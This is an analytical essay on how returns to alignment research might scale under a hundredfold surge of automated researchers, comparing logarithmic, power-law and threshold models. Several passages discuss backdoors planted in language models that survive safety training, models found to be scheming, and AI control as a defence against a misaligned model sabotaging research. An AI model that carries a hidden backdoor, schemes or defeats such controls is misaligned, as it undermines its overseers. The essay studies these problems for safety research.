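The assumption that no discovery dominates is harder to defend. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in effect reject it, because they think alignment needs a radical advance. If they are right, the field's actual progress will barely move until someone makes that advance, and then jump. Cotton-Barratt recommends the model of a single problem for this situation, or perhaps a hybrid of the two models. Expected returns can still be logarithmic in the single-problem model, but a developer gets only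 one surge. Without many small problems to average out the luck, the developer will end up with either a solution or very little.

A probability also can't exceed 1, so the box model has to stop rising at y. The base-case surge would hit that limit only if y were less than 4.4 doublings above the present stock, which would mean being sure that 105,000 researcher-years are enough. Few people have grounds for that much confidence. But anyone who expects each doubling to add more than 23 percentage points is predicting certain success within the surge, and should use a curve that flattens.

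Finally, some problems are known to need a minimum amount of work. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that always takes 1,000 units of work. The task can't be completed with less than 1,000 units, and the most likely totals may be just above that. Alignment could have such a minimum if every solution needs a long program of testing on the systems it is meant for. A surge that took the field past the minimum would then be worth far more than logarithmic returns would give, provided that extra labor can speed up the testing. Other problems have a known maximum, because a slow method is sure to solve them with a known amount of work, but no one has such a method for alignment.

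### Returns that beat a logarithm

We can also think of research as a search in which only the best idea counts. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) works out how the best idea improves as researchers try more ideas. After K independent tries, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as quality rises.

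If the tail is exponential, meaning that each further step up in quality makes ideas rarer by the same factor, the quality of the best idea grows with the logarithm of K, the number of tries. If quality follows a normal distribution, very good ideas are rarer still, and the best one improves only with the square root of the logarithm. A Pareto tail has many more outstanding ideas, and the quality of the best one grows as K^(1/β), where a lower β means a thicker tail. If β is 2, a hundred times as many tries produce a best idea ten times as good. Returns to the same search can therefore follow either a logarithm or a power law, and a small number of tries gives little evidence of which, because it rarely includes anything from far out in the tail.

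Jones also shows that the result can change when new ideas combine older ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, or about a million for 20 ingredients. If researchers can find the best of all these recipes, its quality grows in proportion to N, even with an exponential tail. The model allows nearly all the recipes to be bad, which addresses the economist George Akerlof's reported objection that most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

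The gain depends on measuring effort by the number of ingredients. If researchers have to test each recipe separately, every new ingredient doubles their work, and progress is again logarithmic in the number of tests. AARs that ran a hundred times as many experiments would then make only logarithmic progress. To do better, they would have to judge most combinations without testing them, perhaps by understanding why some techniques work together.

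The post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* examines the same question for thinking longer without gathering new data. Most of its models give logarithmic returns or worse. Generating many proposals and picking the best gives at most logarithmic returns unless the quality of proposals follows a heavy-tailed distribution like the Pareto. Searching a tree of possible plans gives logarithmic returns if each extra level of depth adds the same gain, because the number of branches multiplies at every level. Good judgment about which branches to skip reduces the number to search, but that number usually still grows exponentially with depth. If lines of inquiry differ in promise by orders of magnitude and researchers start with the most promising, their total gains may even approach a ceiling.

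The post describes some ways returns could be better than logarithmic. The quality of proposals might have a heavy tail, which would help if researchers can also tell in advance which ones are outstanding. Gains might grow with the depth of the search. Or a researcher might improve an existing proposal step by step instead of starting over, which requires serial work. According to the post, extra computation that runs only in parallel can't do better, asymptotically, than generating many proposals and choosing among them.

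This gives faster AARs another advantage over more AARs, besides avoiding the duplication that λ measures. A fast agent can revise one line of thought many times, while a thousand copies that don't communicate can only produce a thousand first attempts. The case for a heavy tail is weaker in alignment than in fields with clear tests, because an outstanding idea in conceptual research is of little use if no one can tell it from a plausible bad one, and telling them apart is often hard on fuzzy tasks.

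The empirical examples in the post mostly support logarithmic returns. The author cites the AI systems AlphaCode and AlphaZero, which appear to improve by equal steps with each doubling of the computation they use when running, and OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, whose accuracy on many benchmarks shows a similar pattern. The author concedes that whether the steps look equal depends on the scale used for results. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy is one percentage point, but it halves the number of errors. A claim of logarithmic returns to alignment research therefore needs a measure of progress that people would accept for its own sake.

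### A rule for people who know little

Some readers of this literature treat logarithmic returns as a default assumption, to be replaced when better information is available. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends using this assumption to compare causes. It defines tractability as the fraction of a problem we would expect doubling the resources to solve, and takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same expected 10%. The author thinks few solvable problems are that hard. If that is right, alignment would be unlikely to gain much less than 1% per doubling.

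The author allows exceptions, and some of them fit parts of alignment. Clearing a huge pile of trash from a backyard takes about the same effort per load, so returns are linear until the trash is gone. Auditing an AI system's training data is similar, and a hundred times the labor could check nearly a hundred times as much of it. For other problems, no one knows where to start. Physicists don't work on teleportation for this reason, and the core of alignment may be similar if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right. A single doubling of labor could be nearly worthless on such a problem, and the value of several doublings would depend on whether AARs could find a plan of attack.

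One commenter called the law "essentially an ignorance prior" and gave COVID vaccines as a counterexample. When the disease emerged, going from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably raised the chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Anyone who knew roughly what a vaccine program involved could have estimated the returns much better than a logarithm would. The commenter accepted that some problems yield to many small contributions with logarithmic returns, but thought them much rarer than problems for which a logarithm is merely a sensible guess.

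It is fair to criticize using one logarithm for the whole surge. A developer can estimate the cost per item of data audits directly, and for experiments with a score, it can measure how the score changes with more agents. Neither is possible for conceptual research, so the ignorance prior is hard to improve on there.

Even there, the way people define the problem can make returns look steadier than they are. Another commenter suggested that people tend to redefine problems so that most of the work always remains to be done. Few would describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. If researchers redefine alignment with each generation of AI systems, every doubling of effort could appear to solve a similar share of the problem even though the problem keeps changing.

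## What each curve predicts for a hundredfold surge

In the base case, a normal year raises the effort stock from 5,000 researcher-years to 6,000, and the surge year raises it to 105,000. The calculations below apply each curve to those figures. They leave out the parallelization penalty unless they give a value for λ. The inputs are invented, so every result is an illustration. In the formulas, E₀ is the stock at the start of the year and E₁ is the stock at the end.

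### The calculations

Under logarithmic returns, a year's progress is proportional to log₂(E₁ ÷ E₀), the number of times the stock doubles. The stock grows by 0.26 of a doubling in a normal year and 4.4 doublings in the surge year, so 100 times the labor yields about 17 times a normal year's progress. If λ is 0.55, Greenblatt's median estimate, the stock reaches only 17,600 and the surge yields about 7 times a normal year's progress. A thousandfold surge with no penalty yields about 29 times a normal year's progress, so the extra 900,000 researcher-years add less than the first 100,000.

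Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, progress is proportional to √E₁ − √E₀. The square root of the stock rises by 6.7 in a normal year and by 253 in the surge year, so the surge year produces 37.5 times as much progress. This ratio would be 100 with an exponent of 1 and 19 with an exponent of 0.1. As the exponent approaches zero, the ratio approaches 17, the same as for a logarithm. A logarithm and a power law with a very small exponent therefore still nearly agree after a 21-fold rise in the stock, so telling them apart matters less than it might seem.

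If alignment has a known threshold of exactly one million researcher-years, the surge year brings the total to 105,000 and leaves the problem unsolved, as it would be after a normal year.

When the threshold is unknown, the prediction is a probability of success. Suppose the difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years. The range starts at the present stock because that much work has already failed to produce a solution. The chance of a solution during the year is then ln(E₁ ÷ E₀) ÷ ln(1,000), which is 2.6% in a normal year and 44% in the surge year.

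The Pareto distribution, the other model of ignorance about difficulty, gives a chance of success of 1 − (E₀ ÷ E₁)^α. With α at 1, the chance is 17% in a normal year and 95% in the surge year. With α at 0.5, the chances are 9% and 78%. The table also includes an α of 0.15, at which the next doubling of the stock has about a 10% chance of success.

| Curve | Normal year | Hundredfold surge | Hundredfold surge, λ = 0.55 | Thousandfold surge |
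|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effort stock at the end of the year* | 6,000 | 105,000 | 17,600 | 1,005,000 |
| *Progress, as a multiple of a normal year's* | | | | |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 17 | 7 | 29 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 1 | 37.5 | 9 | 138 |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 1,000 |
| *Chance of a solution during the year* | | | | |
| Known threshold of 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Even on a log scale, 5,000 to 5 million | 2.6% | 44% | 18% | 77% |
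| Pareto, α = 1 | 17% | 95% | 72% | 99.5% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 9% | 78% | 47% | 93% |
| Pareto, α = 0.15 | 2.7% | 37% | 17% | 55% |

An α of 1 implies an even chance of solving the problem by the time the stock doubles, which would take only five normal years, and few people who work on alignment are that hopeful. An α of 0.15 and the even spread give almost the same chance in a normal year, 2.7% and 2.6%, so a person can't choose between them by gut feeling about next year's prospects. But their predictions differ by seven percentage points for the hundredfold surge and by 22 points for the thousandfold one.

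The row for the known threshold shows 100% only because of the round numbers chosen. The thousandfold surge passes the million mark by half a percent, so losing 1% of the added work would drop the result from 100% to zero.

The logarithm's 17 means 17 times the progress of the coming year, not 17 years of progress, because later years of equal effort would yield less. At a constant 1,000 researcher-years a year, the field would need a century to reach the same stock. If its yearly additions kept growing by 21%, the rate *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found for technical AI safety, it would need about 16 years. These times are the same for all the curves, which differ only in how much progress they predict from a given amount of work.

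### The unit of progress

The top rows of the table give progress as a multiple, which depends on the unit used to measure progress. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes the standard presentation of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the effort stock behind chips doubles every ten years. Each doubling of the effort stock then goes with five doublings of the transistor count. The same data therefore show a power law with an exponent of 5 if progress is measured in transistors, and logarithmic returns if it is measured in doublings of the transistor count.

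If the base case followed this pattern, the surge would multiply the transistor count by about four million, while a normal year would multiply it by 2.5. The surge would yield 2.7 million times a normal year's progress if progress is measured in added transistors, but only 17 times if it is measured in doublings. A claim that returns are logarithmic therefore means little without a stated unit of progress.

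The same conversion works on the Pareto rows. At an α of 1, the surge raises the chance of success from 17% to 95%, less than a sixfold increase. But a normal year produces 0.26 halvings of the chance that the problem stays unsolved, and the surge produces 4.4, which is again a ratio of 17. Both counts are proportional to α, so the ratio is 17 for every α.

Rescher (2006) argues in *Quality Retardation*, a chapter of *Epistemetrics*, that high-quality information grows more slowly than information as a whole, and that the higher the standard of quality, the slower the growth. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* confirmed this pattern in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, but it also found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when it counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. It notes that one can model the quality levels as roots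 of total output, but a square root is not equivalent to the logarithm that Rescher uses for first-rate work.

So one surge could fit several rows of the table at once. If the total number of findings is proportional to effort, the surge might yield 100 times as many routine findings as a normal year, 37.5 times as many good ones and 17 times as many first-rate ones. People who disagree about whether AARs are transforming alignment research may be counting findings of different quality.

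The logarithmic and square-root curves are easy to confuse, even for careful readers. A review of *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Rescher's law that knowledge grows with the logarithm of information, but then says that doubling knowledge takes four times the information. That would be true under a square-root law, whereas a logarithmic law requires squaring the quantity of information. Starting from the base case's stock, doubling knowledge would take a total of 20,000 researcher-years under the square-root law and 25 million under the logarithmic one, if the logarithm starts at a single researcher-year. The reviewer also raises a worry that applies here, which is that Rescher seems to use several conceptions of knowledge, and his quantitative laws may depend on which one he has in mind.

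### What to count in alignment

The number of problems solved is the most obvious measure of alignment progress, and it suits the model of a field with many separate problems. But the count depends on how the problems are divided. The ten kinds of misbehavior in the August study could have been grouped into five or split into fifty. Chen and colleagues also caution that their benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Benchmarks must be curated again for each model as the tasks become too easy, so a problem that counts as solved on today's model may have to be reopened for the next one.

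The share of failures removed ranges from 0 to 100%, but calculating it requires knowing how many failures there are. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) distinguishes observed alignment, which is measured by the evaluation in use, from audited alignment, which also counts failures found by a further audit, and from true alignment, which would require knowing every failure. If an audit finds some of the hidden failures and raises no false alarms, the audited figure can be too high but never too low. In Canale's toy model, observed alignment stays at 100% while true alignment falls. This happens because Canale assumes that the undetected failures are also the ones that grow fastest with model size, but nothing rules out the same combination in real systems.

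In a small experiment, Canale planted backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior, in language models of five sizes. When he knew the trigger, he could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples, but safety training that didn't use the trigger failed at four of the five sizes. A surge that worked through a list of known failures would look very productive by this measure, but could leave something like the backdoor in place.

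Another of Canale's measures is the effort needed to keep meeting a fixed safety target as models grow. He models that effort as proportional to N^α, where N is a measure of capability such as model size and this α is unrelated to the Pareto one. In public data on training classifiers to resist attacks, the computation needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60. If alignment research as a whole followed that exponent, a 21-fold rise in the effort stock would cover models 160 times as large. With an exponent of 1.5, it would cover models less than eight times as large. The exponent for training one kind of classifier is weak evidence about research labor, but the measure is attractive because developers want to know how capable a system they can safely build.

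The probability that a system is safe is the quantity closest to what people ultimately care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls its estimate of this probability an "overall safety assessment". This estimate is an awkward measure of progress because good research can lower it, for instance by discovering that a model is scheming. It also can't exceed 100%, so no logarithm or power law can describe it over the whole range.

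It can even make steady progress look like a threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and measures safety knowledge by how much it cuts that hazard. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The table below starts from two values of H and halves each repeatedly.

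| Halvings of the hazard | Catastrophe risk if H starts at 1.39 | Catastrophe risk if H starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 29% | 92% |
| 3 | 16% | 71% |
| 4 | 8% | 46% |

Each row represents the same amount of safety knowledge, but in the middle column the biggest gain comes first. In the right-hand column, the first halving barely reduces the risk, and the third and fourth reduce it a great deal. If each doubling of research effort halves the hazard, a developer in this worse situation could see little change in risk early in a surge and wrongly conclude that the research isn't working.

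Percentage points of risk are the right unit for a developer who wants to reduce expected harm, so going from 50% to 29% is worth more than going from 16% to 8%. Halvings are better for extrapolation if they occur at a steady rate. One could forecast in halvings and then convert the result into probability, but Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so the forecast would have to start from someone's judgment.

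### How thresholds combine

The 44% in the table of returns can describe very different situations. Suppose alignment consists of 100 separate problems, and each one's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years of total effort. On average, the surge would then solve 44 of them, and if the difficulties are independent, the actual number would probably fall between 34 and 54. If alignment is instead a single problem with the same range of possible difficulties, the surge has a 44% chance of solving it and otherwise solves nothing. A developer can observe and extrapolate the smooth rise in the number of problems solved when there are many small ones, but when there is one large problem, only the forecast probability of solving it rises smoothly.

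Language models provide a real case of steep curves adding up to a gentle one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied models that make many independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The data fit this for each problem. But averaged over all the problems, failure fell only as a power law, k^(−b), once there were many attempts. (Strictly, the power law is in the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.)

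The reason is a small group of problems with very low p. The easy problems are soon solved, and after that the average depends on how many nearly hopeless ones remain. The power law appears only if the distribution of p has a particular shape near zero, and that shape determines the exponent b. If b were 0.3, making 21 times as many attempts would still leave 40% of the failures.

This could help forecast the results of a surge, at least on tasks with a score. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from the distribution of success rates on single attempts, and in tests on artificial data their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the curve directly. A developer could similarly measure how many alignment tasks its AARs almost never solve before paying for the surge. The forecast would still assume the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to produce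 similar ideas.

Difficulties can be linked in other ways too. Cotton-Barratt warns that when a research question breaks into smaller ones, one of them may contain essentially all the difficulty, so progress on the others helps very little. A field could solve 90 of its 100 problems and be barely closer to its goal.

Much therefore depends on whether safety needs every part solved. The table below uses the same even spread of difficulty for each part and assumes the parts are independent. It also generously assumes that all of the field's research counts toward every part.

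| What a solution requires | Chance in a normal year | Chance in a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | 2.6% | 44% |
| All of three parts | 0.002% | 9% |
| All of ten parts | almost none | 0.03% |
| Any one of three approaches | 8% | 82% |
| Any one of ten approaches | 23% | 99.7% |

When all ten parts are necessary, success depends on the hardest one. An even chance of success then takes about 3.1 million researcher-years, compared with 160,000 for a single problem. Returns also stop diminishing. Doubling from 2.5 million to 5 million researcher-years raises the chance of having all ten parts from 35% to 100%, a larger gain than all the earlier doublings combined. A surge that stops at 105,000 researcher-years gets almost none of that benefit.

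The table assumes that the surge increases effort equally on every part of the problem. Suppose the problem has two parts, one empirical and one conceptual, that must both be solved, and that the base case's numbers apply to each separately. If AARs multiply the effort on both parts by 100, the chance of solving both within the year is 19%. If they multiply only the empirical effort, the chance is 1.2%.

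Canale's toy model gives another reason to look at the worst part instead of the average. In it, correcting failures uses up some of an AI model's capability, and different kinds of failure grow at different rates as AI models get larger. Canale proves that the fastest-growing kind of failure that developers correct determines the long-run outcome. In one of his examples, the exponent fitted to the model sizes a player sees is 0.91, which looks sustainable because it is below 1. But one kind of failure has an exponent of 1.15, so the corrections eventually use up all the spare capability.

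The field may not have reached the hardest part of alignment yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, considers how hard alignment might be using a scale from his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from the steam engine through the Apollo program to P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo, because people can still check directly what today's models do and the misaligned ones so far have been easy to catch. Overseeing systems smarter than their overseers is a different problem, and so is training an AI to pursue goals over long periods without teaching it to seek power.

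If Hubinger is right, beliefs about difficulty may cluster around separate values. Cotton-Barratt expects a probability distribution with a single smooth peak unless people have distinct ideas of how the task is likely to be completed, and for alignment they do. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that 10,000 researcher-years are enough and a 60% chance that it takes 400,000. For that person, a fivefold surge is as good as a hundredfold one, because both pass 10,000 and neither comes near 400,000.

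There is also good reason to doubt that safety needs every part, because different protections can cover for one another. Hubinger describes AI control, which means making it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage its research, as a second layer of defense in case the alignment problems aren't all solved in time. The more independently such layers fail, the closer the lower rows of the table are to the truth. But a single clever, misaligned system might defeat all the layers in the same way, in which case having ten would add little protection over having one.

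A safety requirement can create a threshold even when knowledge builds up smoothly. Gan asks what it would take to keep the hazard below a fixed ceiling of about 5% a month, up to and including AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. His scenario, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires a 57-fold cut in that final system's hazard, or 5.8 halvings. Five halvings would still save many lives in expectation but would leave the hazard above the ceiling.

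The scenario also has strongly diminishing returns to computation. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computation, and the other half grows with the square root of computation, so 20 times the safety computation produces only 2.74 times the learning. Gan doesn't consider a hundredfold increase, but the same formula gives 5.5 times the learning. Over a year, that would cut the hazard nearly 300-fold, far more than the ceiling requires. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the cut is only 17-fold, which is too little to meet the ceiling.

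If the surge fails under the even spread of difficulty, the next doubling has an 18% chance of success instead of 10%, but it takes another 105,000 researcher-years. The surge could also fail because the idea behind it was bad. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who tries one approach after another and can't be sure whether a failure means a bad idea or a hard problem. If thousands of AARs have all tried much the same idea, a bad idea is the more likely explanation.

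### Which inputs matter most

How AI labor converts to research effort affects the results more than the choice between a logarithm and a square root. If an AAR-hour is worth a quarter of a human hour, the surge adds 25,000 researcher-years and yields about 10 times a normal year's progress under a logarithm, down from 17. If λ is also 0.55, the surge adds only about 3,100 researcher-years and yields 2.7 times a normal year's progress. A square-root law gives 2.9 times, so the two curves hardly differ. The chance of a solution under the even spread of difficulty falls from 44% to 7%.

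Under a logarithm, a larger starting stock reduces what the surge achieves but raises its multiple of a normal year's progress. With 50,000 researcher-years already accumulated instead of 5,000, the surge produces 1.6 doublings instead of 4.4, yet it achieves 55 times as much as a normal year instead of 17 times. The multiple rises because a normal year's progress falls by a larger proportion than the surge's. Doublings are therefore the better measure for comparing fields, or the same field at different dates.

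With the even spread, the surge has a 44% chance of solving a single problem of unknown difficulty. Raising the upper limit on difficulty tenfold, to 50 million researcher-years, lowers that chance to 33%, and lowering the limit tenfold raises it to 66%. The chance varies more in the Pareto model, from 37% to 95% over the values of α in the table. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may find it easier to judge the plausible range of difficulty than to choose an α, which is a practical reason to prefer the even spread.

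The way the parts fit together matters more than any of these inputs. With the same surge and the same spread of difficulty, the chance of success is 0.03% if alignment has ten independent parts that are all necessary, and 99.7% if any one of ten independent approaches would be enough. If the ten difficulties are perfectly correlated, the chance is 44% in both cases. Adding AARs does little to settle which description is right unless some of them work on that question.

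## How far the historical record reaches

Economists have measured the returns to research in many fields, and their estimates are the obvious source for the right curve and λ. In most of those fields, yearly research effort rose by a factor of 25 or less over several decades, whereas in the base case it rises by a factor of 100 in one year.

### How economists estimate returns

Recent estimates mostly use an idea production function, a formula that relates the growth of a technology to the research put into it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

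growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this model, where I is the research effort per year and θ (theta) is a constant. A is again the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and β is the exponent for rising difficulty. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. In the long run, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 0.3, effort has to rise about tenfold to double the technology. If r is 5, doubling the effort makes the technology 32 times better.

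The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research inputs. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity in the United States (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs grew by 5.15% a year, which makes r about 0.27. This shortcut works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can fail badly otherwise. For the chess program Stockfish, it gives 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 when they fitted a statistical model to the detailed data.

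Both methods assume the shape of the curve. If λ is 1, the formula implies that A ends up proportional to the effort stock raised to the power r. Returns are then a power law when measured in A and logarithmic when measured in doublings of A. The formula rules out a ceiling or a threshold, so the data determine only how steep the curve is. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a similar complaint about the popular conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. It accepts that the conclusion holds in the specification the economists adopted, but questions why that specification should be the benchmark.

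### What the studies cover

Bloom, Jones and colleagues assembled the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. For diseases, they counted publications instead. In the table below, the chess figures come from Erdil and colleagues, and those for algorithms from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The other rows come from Bloom and colleagues, with r calculated assuming λ is 1. Drugs and diseases have no r because the study didn't measure their progress as a growth rate.

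| Field | Period | Rise in yearly research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 5 |
| Seeds for four crops | 1969–2009 | 6- to 23-fold | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | |
| Cancer and heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 14- to 24-fold | |
| Listed US companies | three decades | 1.6- to 4-fold | 0.6 to 1.1 |
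| Chess software | 2013–2024 | about 10-fold | 0.8 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | 1970–2014 | 12- to 25-fold | 4 |

The figure for chess assumes that effort grew at its average rate, 23% a year, throughout the period. For algorithms, Forethought estimated research effort from the number of US programming jobs and computer science degrees, and warns readers to be especially cautious about the result.

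The size of each rise depends on which research one counts as part of the field. The published version of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) also gives the 18-fold rise for chips, but other ways of counting companies' research give anything from 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, but this is weak evidence about very large increases. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the rise comes from one company growing from almost nothing. For corn, adding research on crop protection cuts the rise from 23-fold to about 5-fold.

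Computer vision may be a real exception. Erdil and colleagues studied four more kinds of software, using a single figure for each one's progress over 4 to 21 years. Forethought lists the resulting values of r as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. Dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by r gives a rough estimate of how much effort grew. By this estimate, effort grew 7- or 8-fold in three of the fields and several hundredfold in computer vision between 2012 and 2022. Hardly anyone applied deep learning to images in 2012, so a rise of that size is possible. But the published range for computer vision's r, 0.8 to 2.4, is consistent with anything from 50-fold to 100,000-fold growth.

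The most consistent finding is that research productivity, or growth per researcher, has fallen. Bloom and colleagues found declines in more than 85% of the companies they studied and in nearly all the fields. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that applied their method outside the United States and found the same pattern. One exception is cotton, where research productivity rose slightly when the count included crop protection.

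### What a surge needs that r leaves out

A forecast of a sudden surge needs λ itself, but the historical data say little about it. Suppose research effort has grown at a steady rate g for a long time and then jumps a hundredfold for one year. Under the idea production function, that year produces as much progress as

ln(1 + λg × 100^λ) ÷ λg

years of ordinary growth. Neither β nor r appears in this expression. The table applies it to a field growing at 4.3% a year, like research in the US economy, and to one growing at 21% a year, like technical AI safety.

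| λ | Years of ordinary progress, field growing 4.3% a year | Field growing 21% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5 |

These results use the same λ to discount both past effort and the surge, which avoids counting duplication twice. The slower-growing field is more sensitive to λ because, at 4.3% growth a year, it has built up a large stock relative to its yearly effort, so a heavily discounted surge adds little to it.

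Data from steady growth can't show which row is right, because they determine only the ratio λ/β. In the US data, research inputs and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes about 67 yearly observations only as informative as about three for separating the two exponents. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they can't rule out zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect. They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers drove US productivity growth must have independent reasons. That is a fair description of what this dataset can show, though most people do have such reasons, since new technology has to come from somewhere.

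Computer chess gives a clearer answer because effort varied more independently of progress. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of test games run on Stockfish's testing platform and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate may still be off because people could have run more tests when the program seemed promising. It also applies to automated tests of a chess program, not to researchers.

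Older studies disagree even more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reviews them and lists estimates of the exponent on research effort from 0.10 to 0.85. A hundredfold surge would count as a 1.6-fold increase at the low end and a 50-fold increase at the high end. The paper also lists studies in which existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues found. Many of the studies used patents to measure progress, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can affect such estimates without any change in research.

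### Three curves with the same past

Suppose an economist did know λ. The shape of the curve would still be uncertain, as a worked example shows. In the base case, imagine that the field's data begin when its effort stock was 250 researcher-years and end at the present 5,000, a 20-fold range. Three curves can agree exactly at both ends:

- a logarithm
- a power law with an exponent of 0.2
- a saturating curve, in which progress is proportional to 1 − (250 ÷ E)^0.2, where E is the effort stock

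The table counts all the progress made within the range as 1 unit.

| Effort stock (researcher-years) | Logarithm | Power law | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (data begin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,120 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 (present) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17,600 (surge, λ = 0.55) | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| 105,000 (surge, λ = 1) | 2.02 | 2.86 | 1.56 |
| 500,000 | 2.54 | 4.35 | 1.73 |

Within the range of the data, neither the power law nor the saturating curve differs from the logarithm by more than about 7% of the total gain. To tell the three curves apart, an economist would need a measure of progress accurate to within a few percent over the whole period, and alignment research has no such measure. At 500,000 researcher-years, a hundred times beyond the data, the power law is about 70% above the logarithm, and the saturating curve, which can never exceed 2.2, is about 30% below it.

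For the base-case surge with no parallelization penalty, the saturating curve predicts a little over half as much new progress as the field has made so far. The logarithm predicts about as much, and the power law nearly twice as much. The highest forecast is therefore more than three times the lowest, even though all three curves fit the past about equally well.

Good information about the present would help more than a slightly longer history. When the curves match only at the two ends of the data, the power law's forecast for the surge is 83% above the logarithm's, and the saturating curve's is 45% below it. If a forecaster knew exactly how much progress the coming year would bring without a surge, and matched the curves to that instead, these gaps would shrink to 35% and 24%. Measuring the current rate of progress carefully is probably a better use of effort than reconstructing what the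 field looked like decades ago.

Medical research shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In Bloom and colleagues' data, cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then less productive. The gain from each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. An economist who fitted a curve in 1985 could reasonably have predicted increasing returns.

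The chess engine Stockfish improved unexpectedly and abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to the first 80% of the data and predicting the rest, and they deliberately included the jump in the first part. They explain that otherwise the test would mostly have compared how well each version of the model happened to allow for a large jump. A field's past can easily lack an example of the kind of advance that matters most later. For alignment, that could be the radical advance that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are waiting for.

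### Level, speed and kind of worker

A surge differs from past growth in the level of effort, how fast effort rises, and who does the work. Considering these separately helps because history is much more informative about the level of effort than about the other two.

A stock of 105,000 researcher-years would be far above anything in alignment's past, but other fields have reached that level. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people already do some kind of research on AI software, so that field puts in at least as much effort every year as the base-case surge adds. The surge's 21-fold increase in the stock also has a precedent in the US economy, where yearly research effort has risen 23-fold, which implies a similar rise in the stock if growth is steady. Experience from larger fields is therefore relevant to whether returns keep diminishing smoothly at that level,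 though alignment's problems may not resemble theirs.

The speed of a hundredfold surge has almost no precedent in these data. Among the fields Bloom and colleagues studied, effort grew fastest in clinical trials for breast cancer, at 9.0% a year. A hundredfold rise takes about 50 years at that rate, and more than a century at the whole economy's 4.3% a year. Bloom and colleagues say that λ may differ in the short run. They think duplication and a shortage of talent could well hold back a field that doubled its research within one year, but would probably matter less if the growth were gradual. A value of λ taken from gradual growth is therefore likely to be too high for a surge of human researchers. A surge of AI copies wouldn't face the same shortage of talent, but the copies could easily duplicate one another's work.

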